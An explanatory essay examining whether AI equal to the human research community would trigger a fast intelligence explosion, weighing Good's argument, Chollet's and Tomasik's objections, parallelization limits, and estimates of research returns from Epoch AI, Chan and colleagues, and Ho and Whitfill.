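# Would an AI equal to the human research community cause a fast intelligence explosion?

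## What would it mean for an AI to match the human research community?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up enormously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mechanism is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This is already partly happening. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the leading companies want to automate the rest of their research.

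Some forecasters expect AI to far surpass human ability soon after it can do AI research as well as people can. Others expect progress to speed up at that point but remain gradual. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found people in the field divided on the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

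1. People will one day build a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So that machine will be able to design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine will be a better designer in its turn, and so will each of its successors, without the gains dwindling away from one generation to the next. (This is the step in dispute.)
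5. So machine intelligence will rise far above the human level.

Good left premise 4 unstated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the repetition as implicit in Good's idea: one system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers needs it for the last step, from AI somewhat better than the most intelligent human to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

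The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not much better at design, or if returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain in one generation that yields only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after that. If the halving continues forever, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. If every generation gained 10 per cent instead, intelligence would rise more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. AI can do AI research in both cases, so that ability alone does not guarantee an explosion.

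Even the hundredfold rise could be fast or slow, depending on how long each generation takes. Fifty generations would take about a year at one week each, but a century at two years each.

### One researcher, the whole field, and beyond

Good measured his machine against "any man however clever". But it takes thousands of people to build a modern AI system, working on different parts of it and borrowing from each other. "AI that can do AI research as well as humans" could therefore mean at least three importantly different things.

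Matching the human research community could mean having an AI equal to one good researcher, able to choose a problem, design an experiment, write the code and interpret the result. A single system like that would add one researcher's work to the field. Matching the community could also mean community-level AI, which is AI systems whose combined output in AI research equals that of all human AI researchers. None of those systems has to be cleverer than the best human, since the comparison is between totals. Or it could mean AI that surpasses the field, either by doing a year of the field's work in a month or by finding things the field would have missed.

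The popular story moves through these levels very quickly. As Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* recounts it, a company builds an AI as capable as its top researchers, runs millions of instances, applies their breakthroughs to the next generation, and arrives at superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has more levels. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to one of its chapters, lists them in order as human level, a "crossover" past which most of the input to further growth comes from the AI itself, a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, and "strong superintelligence". Community-level AI is a much lower bar than Bostrom's civilisation level, because it concerns one field of research and counts the combined work of many systems.

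An AI that matches one researcher may still fall short of a whole field, which is an argument against sudden takeoff. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, considers a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. If output scales in proportion to speed, it would do the work of 10,000 engineers. Tomasik expects far more than 10,000 AI developers to be at work by the time such a machine exists, so it would not outproduce them. But he adds that with enough hardware, the AI could copy itself until its total thinking time far exceeded that of the human experts. He regards speed and copying as perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers.

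The gap between matching one researcher and matching the whole field looks small because AI systems can be copied. It takes decades to train one human researcher. Training an AI system is also slow and expensive, but the company can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They put its capacity for running models at about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text about the length of a short word. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for an error of about ten times in either direction. Frontier companies (those building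 the most capable systems) now employ thousands of researchers.

They took the method from the research group Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent, but Epoch's calculation shows how much the result depends on the conversion from tokens to people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* combines two conversions. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, and the other uses the number of tokens that the model GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length. The combined estimate is about 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A cruder method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000. Even that is about ten times the combined staff of the frontier companies, which Epoch puts at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

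These headcounts describe a workforce that does not exist yet, and they have several limitations. Epoch counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computation as today's systems. If the first one needed a thousand times more for a day's work, their estimate would fall from 20 million to 20,000, which is roughly the size of the present field. They also assign all of OpenAI's capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. Headcounts don't measure how much research gets done, and Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

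Still, a margin of a thousandfold or more leaves room for a lot of error. If the central estimate is even roughly right, community-level AI would probably follow soon after the first AI equal to a good researcher, perhaps as soon as a company could reassign its chips. It is much less clear whether AI would then far surpass the field, because that depends on how much a field gains from a much larger staff without more of its other resources.

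### Where AI progress comes from

Those other resources matter because research talent is only one of the things that make AI better. Companies also spend money on more and better chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Companies also improve their data, which includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, more recently, the model's own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. And they find better algorithms, meaning better model designs and better procedures for training and running the models.

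Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get the same AI performance from less computation. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months, or a little over sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Price is a looser measure of algorithmic progress, though, because it also reflects cheaper chips.

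Researchers combine progress in chips and algorithms into one measure called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computation to train a model that reaches a certain test score. A year later, it can reach the same score with 250 units by using better methods, which is fourfold algorithmic progress. It has also doubled its stock of chips, so it can now use 2,000 units for training. With the new methods, those 2,000 units do what 8,000 would have done a year before, so effective compute has grown eightfold.

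The single multiplier is a simplification, because a new method's value can depend on how much computation is used in training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a great deal of computation and fairly small ones when it trains with little.

If the company in the example had bought no chips, its effective compute would still have grown fourfold. Much of the dispute concerns this case. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on it partly because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

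The feedback comes from a similar multiplication. In the models Ord examines, AI labour equals computing power times the AI's efficiency. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation for a day's work, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who can then look for further efficiency gains. Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour, not intelligence, because the researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on raising its own ability.

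### Fast, slow and discontinuous takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts as little as minutes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term differently. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would raise economic growth from a little under 3 per cent a year to about 19 per cent a year over those four years.

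A discontinuity is a jump that delivers at once what the earlier trend would have taken many years to deliver. Progress can be very fast without one. If a measure of AI capability doubles every year, and the doubling time then shrinks to six months, then three months, then six weeks, the takeoff is fast, but each system is only modestly better than the one before. If a new method instead multiplies the measure by 1,000 overnight, and the measure then goes back to doubling once a year, ten years of progress arrive in a day, but the pace of research stays the same.

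Steady progress in AI can look like a sudden jump from the outside. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

The modern dispute dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky argued that an AI's abilities could rise abruptly as it improved itself, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many contributors. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

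That debate involves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether, once AI systems do the research, each round of improvement brings the next one sooner or progress settles at a faster but steady pace. The second is whether AI advances through a few large insights, any of which could bring a sudden jump, or through many small improvements.

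## Would a second research community merely double the pace?

If community-level AI arrives and the human researchers keep working, the field has twice as much research labour as before, so it moves at most twice as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that research capacity cannot exceed human labour plus the AI systems' effective compute, with both in the same units. If the two are equal, capacity can at most double, and two years of progress take at least one year. That would be a big change, but in an intelligence explosion, years of progress happen in months or less.

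So an explosion requires more than AI that equals the human research community. Either the AI workforce must become far larger or more capable than the human one, or each improvement must shorten the wait for the next. Several writers doubt that either will happen just because AI can do AI research.

### Tomasik's two equations

Tomasik begins with the argument he wants to criticise. Let I be the intelligence of AI systems. While people design them, I rises at a constant rate c, which reflects human engineering ability:

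dI/dt = c

Intelligence then follows a straight line, I = I₀ + ct, where I₀ is its starting level. Once AI systems design their own successors, the rate depends on how intelligent they already are:

dI/dt = kI

Now intelligence follows an exponential curve, I = I₀e^(kt), which eventually leaves any straight line far behind.

Tomasik questions whether the moment of the switch is special. Understanding its own source code would help an AI improve itself, but human engineers already understand the code of the systems they build. Those engineers were also far more intelligent than the AI of 2014, when he first wrote the essay, and it is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something that is your equal. If anything, he argues, AI should be "exploding" already, while people vastly smarter than it are improving it. A human-level AI would lose that help. He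 compares AI to a company that can copy the market leader's designs until it catches up, and then has to come up with its own.

He also points out that the constants matter. Say AI starts at 1, people add 0.5 a year, and a self-improving AI would grow at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. The steady progress made by people would stay ahead for more than 26 years. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes a similar point with a savings account. A balance earning 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but nobody experiences a "wealth explosion".

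But community-level AI cannot start that slowly. By definition it does as much research as all the human researchers together, so at the switch its contribution, kI₀, equals c. The curve starts with the same slope as the line and only gets steeper, so it is ahead from the first day. In the example, k would have to be 0.5, not 0.1, and AI would double about every 17 months. If the human researchers keep working too, the rate is c + kI, which starts at twice the old rate and rises from there.

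The constants could therefore delay a takeoff that begins with one AI researcher, but they do much less to delay one that begins with AI equal to the whole research community. In that case, Tomasik's better objection is that the second equation may be wrong to make the rate proportional to I. The problems might get much harder, or the systems might become so complicated that even small improvements take a long time.

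### Chollet and the civilisation that already improves itself

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet argues that human problem-solving ability resides mainly in external tools such as books, computers and science, rather than in brains. In his view, no single person can build a superhuman AI, but civilisation may. Civilisation is therefore already a self-improving system, and it has run for a very long time without exploding. Chollet concludes that better brains would improve one part of the system, and another part would then limit the system.

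In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real, but he doesn't expect it to end in an intelligence explosion.

Chollet (2012) had already offered a small mathematical model in *The Singularity is not coming*. He gave a new field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and took the best set of discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He then modelled an AI whose discoveries speed up its own research, but with each discovery worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The AI's total knowledge levels off, so its speed does too, and because each new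 discovery is worth less, its progress fades to nothing.

The fading follows from the assumption that each discovery is less valuable than the last by a fixed factor. Chollet says that he had no data for the random distributions and that readers should treat the model as something from "a random blog". He also allows two exceptions. If enough big discoveries remain, progress can be exponential for a while. If the AI's resources grow exponentially, it can sustain linear progress or do better. People who expect a software intelligence explosion expect both conditions to hold, because they think that plenty of efficiency gains remain and that each gain enlarges the AI workforce. An explosion that later faded could still have carried AI far beyond human ability.

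Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's description of past progress as roughly linear. In the MIRI reply, he points out that world output has grown exponentially. He mostly agrees that recent science looks linear, but blames human bureaucracy. Some of this is a disagreement about units. If software efficiency doubles every year, efficiency grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly. Efficiency has been growing exponentially for years with people doing most of the research, so exponential growth after automation would not be new. The question is whether the doublings would come faster, and whether they would keep getting faster.

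Yudkowsky's main reply is that we can learn little about a fast feedback loop from a slow one. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, where they have computers but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. If brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in AI design, as Chollet wrote, the next version of their software would take as long to develop as it does now. Yudkowsky guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. Even if that number is wrong, it is hard to believe that the speed-up would make no difference.

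He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, with no record of human games. It surpassed the best human players within three days. This counts against Tomasik's point about bootstraps too, because AlphaGo Zero had no superior player to imitate. However, many research questions lack the unambiguous result that a game of Go has.

### One-off gains and lasting acceleration

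According to Tomasik, Hanson objects that speeding up minds would raise economic output once, and that growth afterwards need not be any faster than before. Planned Obsolescence's *Could AI accelerate economic growth* describes this as the usual effect of a new technology and a common reason for economists to be sceptical about AI. For example, a machine that doubles what each worker makes will double output once, after which growth returns to its normal rate.

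AI research is a bit different because it produces better AI. More research labour can raise the pace, meaning the number of doublings per year. But the pace can rise once without continuing to rise. Each row of the table starts with software efficiency at 1 and doubling once a year, then makes a different change.

| What changes | Efficiency after 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 16 |
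| A one-off tenfold jump, then the old pace | 40 | 160 |
| A one-off rise in pace, to a doubling every six months | 16 | 256 |
| Sustained acceleration: the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last | about 29 | about 40,000 |

The tenfold jump is ahead after two years but behind both of the faster paces after four. A second research community that only doubled the pace would produce the row that reaches 256. Most of the debate about intelligence explosions is over whether the growth in the last row is possible and how long it could last.

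Hanson's point is compatible with very rapid change. On The Jim Rutt Show he described an economy of "ems", which are computer emulations of human brains. He estimates that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and that the economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years now. That is about 180 times today's pace. Growth would be faster because people can copy ems, whereas the time it takes to grow humans limits the economy today. Even if the growth rate then stopped rising, the economy could be unrecognisable within a year.

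The software engineer Steve Newman expects much less. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* he tells a deliberately silly story about a manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, earns more, and ends up making everything on Earth and colonising other planets. Real companies have the same feedback loop but don't take over the world, because a dollar of research can return less than a dollar, in which case each round of gains is smaller than the one before. He gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and $5 million on developing a better process. If the new process is 3 per cent more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself.

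He then applies this to AI research. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling the number of researchers. At 90 per cent, it is like having ten times as many. At 100 per cent, the limit becomes the number of chips, and his rough calculation gives the equivalent of about 100 times the staff, or a million people. The central estimate from Chan and colleagues is 20 times higher. Yet Newman can imagine progress going only twice as fast for several years, or continuing at its existing pace for a bit longer, because the virtual researchers would lack the computing power to test all their ideas, human-written training data would run short, and further improvements would be harder to find.

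Newman presents this as a judgement and limits it to AI at the level of elite human researchers. He finds it conceivable that AI well beyond that level could bring rapid acceleration within months or years. When he wrote, he thought AI was doing only routine coding and helping with training data. The signs he would watch for include whether AI starts doing higher-level research, whether capabilities grow faster than research spending, whether new models still depend on human data, and whether models stay cheap to run.

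### What extra researchers add

A hundred times the staff for twice the pace is a very poor return. To see how poor, it helps to have a number for how well research scales. Economists often assume that the pace of progress varies as research labour raised to a power, written λ (lambda):

pace ∝ labour^λ

This holds the difficulty of the research fixed. A second research community would double the labour, which would double the pace if λ is 1 but multiply it by only about 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The table counts total labour in human research communities, including the original one.

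| Research communities | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 32 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 for technology in general. Newman guesses that a hundred times as many staff would double the pace, which would require an exponent of about 0.15, although he has in mind limits other than the number of researchers, especially computing power.

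One reason for λ to be below 1 is duplication. Unlike a second copy of a robot, a second discovery of the same algorithm adds little. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), a small example from automated research, three AI "laboratories" worked in parallel, each writing 40 papers and sharing its results. They reached higher accuracy sooner than a single laboratory, but the cost rose from $92 to about $280, and they sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing each other's findings. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more "loss and repetition" as developers put more agents on a problem.

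The other reason is that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a researcher needs the result of one experiment to design the next, a thousand colleagues can run other experiments, but they cannot make that result arrive sooner.

Even so, the pace can rise sharply at a low λ if the number of researchers grows enough. The 20 million researchers in the central estimate of Chan and colleagues are about 2,000 times the combined staff of the frontier companies. At λ = 0.5, that multiplies the pace by about 45, so a year's progress takes eight days. The pace would merely double only if λ were about 0.09. A one-off rise in pace could therefore compress years of progress into months, even with no acceleration afterwards. The sceptics are right that an explosion isn't automatic, but duplicated work alone is a weak reason to expect ordinary progress.

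However, nobody has observed a research field grow 2,000-fold overnight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the standard growth model is probably misleading this far outside the range of the data, partly because only so much research can be done in parallel.

This is the central argument of *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), which presents the argument of his paper "The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D". Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI. The usual formula allows for diminishing returns but sets no limit on the pace of research. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the pace, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they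 would have to identify improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

Only a limited number of researchers are useful at any given time. Trammell calls whatever raises that number "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator would raise it for the robot factory by letting engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's agent teams raise it for AI systems working on a shared project. The effective research effort is either the labour available or the amount that current methods can divide up and put back together, whichever is smaller. Trammell thinks labour has usually been the scarcer of the two, but automation could reverse that.

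What follows depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research labour, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

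In the last case, the pace of research rises only once. This can happen even where the usual models predict an explosion. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he says researchers have barely studied the ceiling. To find where extra agents stop helping, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they move the ceiling.

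AI systems may also be able to work together usefully in larger numbers than people can. New copies can begin with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number that can do so. But today's copies think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

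### Faster researchers, and more of them each year

All of this assumes that a larger AI workforce is equivalent to more human researchers working at the same speed. But a developer may be able to run digital researchers faster as well as copy them, and running them faster avoids much of the penalty that comes with adding more researchers. If the whole human research community ran ten times faster, it would do ten years of work in one calendar year, with no more duplication than in ten ordinary years, and each step that depends on another would wait a tenth as long. If everything speeds up together, the pace is proportional to speed × labour^λ.

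If λ is 0.5, the effect of a thousandfold increase in research labour depends on how it is divided between copies and speed. Using it all for copies raises the pace 32 times. Having 100 times as many researchers, each ten times faster, raises the pace 100 times. Using it all for speed raises the pace 1,000 times.

In practice, not everything would speed up equally. Hanson expects ems to run faster on more processors because the brain does much of its work in parallel. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments include long chains of computation, which faster chips can shorten but extra chips cannot. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he guessed that researchers running a thousand times faster would bring a fiftyfold gain. Although he believes in a fast takeoff, his estimate of the initial rise is close to the 32-fold gain that a moderately pessimistic formula, with λ =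 0.5, gives for copying alone.

AI researchers could also become better at research, which a headcount doesn't measure. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. The match is good evidence that human minds combine badly. It supports the sceptics if AI progress means more copies of an average researcher, but counts against them if it means a few much better researchers.

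The strongest objection to the sceptical case is that the AI workforce would grow. A second human community would stay roughly the same size from year to year, while an AI community would grow whenever its research made AI cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

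With difficulty still fixed, this produces acceleration even when λ is well below 1. Suppose the AI workforce doubles its own efficiency in 12 months, and therefore doubles in size. At λ = 0.5 it now works 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 8.5 months. The one after that takes 6 months, then 4.2, then 3. However many doublings there are, they take less than 41 months in total. A lower λ would delay the explosion but not prevent it. At λ = 0.1, the total would be about 15 years.

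No real process can double infinitely many times in 41 months, so something must prevent the growth the calculation predicts. It might be Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, or the time each round of improvement takes, which the calculation ignores by putting every improvement to use at once. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it can still be faster than exponential. The increasing difficulty of research might also prevent it, since the calculation's assumption that research never gets harder is certainly false.

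## When does self-improvement outrun the rising difficulty of research?

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people find the easy ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, as David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). By 2014, the industry needed about eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law.

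AI systems doing AI research would also find each improvement harder to make than the last, but each improvement would let the same chips run more of these systems. Progress speeds up if this workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth law

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses this as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

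Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does all the design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in Tomasik's second equation. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls, and slower if it rises. In one of Bostrom's models, described by Thorstad, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

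The ratio is hard to test because nobody has a unit of intelligence. Economists who study innovation use a more practical version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour, and λ is how well research scales with it (below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work).
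- β (beta) is how quickly research gets harder. Each doubling of A makes the next 1 per cent improvement 2^β times as hard.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the starting pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

This is again Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. While people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth requires more and more researchers, as the chip industry found.

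Full automation changes L. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to how efficiently they run, so L = kA for some constant k. Putting that into the formula, and writing c for all the constants together, gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

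Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time. Progress therefore accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

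### Why r above 1 need not mean fast

Suppose the first doubling after automation takes six months, and λ is 0.6. The table compares two values of β.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Software level after 2 years (start = 1) | about 38 | about 10 |
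| Software level after 3 years | about 1,800 | about 24 |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, infinitely many doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. This is an intelligence explosion in theory, but it starts slowly. The pace of progress takes 23 months to double and nearly 42 months to rise tenfold. After a year, software would be 4.5 times as good as at the start, compared with 3.7 times in the case where progress fizzles out. With the noisy measurements now available, it would be hard to tell which of the two was under way.

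The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, rather than their ratio r, and on how long the first doubling takes. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, r would still be 1.5, but the infinite series would take about 36 years. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. In the table's "explosive" case, it improves by a factor of 3.4 in the same period.

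If r is above 1, progress accelerates. But the speed of progress in the first year or two depends much less on r than on how much the new AI workforce increases research at the start.

### How researchers have estimated r

Nobody has seen a fully automated research field, so all the estimates come from human research. They divide the number of times software efficiency doubled in some period by the number of times research effort doubled. Efficiency is easier to measure than effort. For instance, researchers can compare the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test with the amount needed a few years earlier. For effort, most estimates use a stand-in, such as the number of researchers or published papers.

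Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r that Epoch AI had made this way. The central estimate was 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also made their own rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent.

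Eth and Davidson then raised the figures, because most of these estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Each might double r. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, but they cut it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers had more chips every year in the period the data cover. These adjustments are judgement calls, and each is large enough to move a middling estimate across the threshold.

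Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted published papers in three subfields.

| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

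All three central values are above 1, and the whole interval is above 1 for language models, the most relevant of the three. But Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these estimates. On the input side, papers on language leave out contributions from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. On the output side, they had only an average rate of improvement for the whole period, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

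Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort inside a single company, OpenAI. Since late 2022, its spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models has roughly tripled each year. They give computing two thirds of the weight, which puts r at about 0.96. Like counting papers, this method leaves out work done elsewhere. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would push r up. Two reasonable methods therefore give nearly 1.9 and slightly less than 1 for the same field. Neither figure allows for experiments that need computing power as well as researchers. Ho and Whitfill's rough adjustment for this would bring all their estimates below 1.

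They conclude that little more can be learned from the historical data and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would give different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and count the useful innovations each produces. Another would measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, since they think an explosion would be less likely if most of the progress came from data. They admit that some of these tests would need enough computing power for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

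Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software would improve if the estimates were right. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software would then raise the growth rate by 31 per cent, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. Progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks.

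The calculation is correct, but a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if they never duplicated each other's work and each newcomer made the rest more productive. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and explain that the data can't separate λ from β, though they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable. The 17-month figure, however, depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same but λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, it takes a little over three years.

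Starting from today's pace is cautious, though, because Eth and Davidson guess that the much larger AI workforce would cut the first doubling to a month or two. If it took one month, the forecast would fall from 17 months to less than four. The 17-month forecast is therefore somewhere in the middle of a very wide range, and that range leaves out the possibility that r is not above 1.

### More researchers or better ones

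All of these estimates treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

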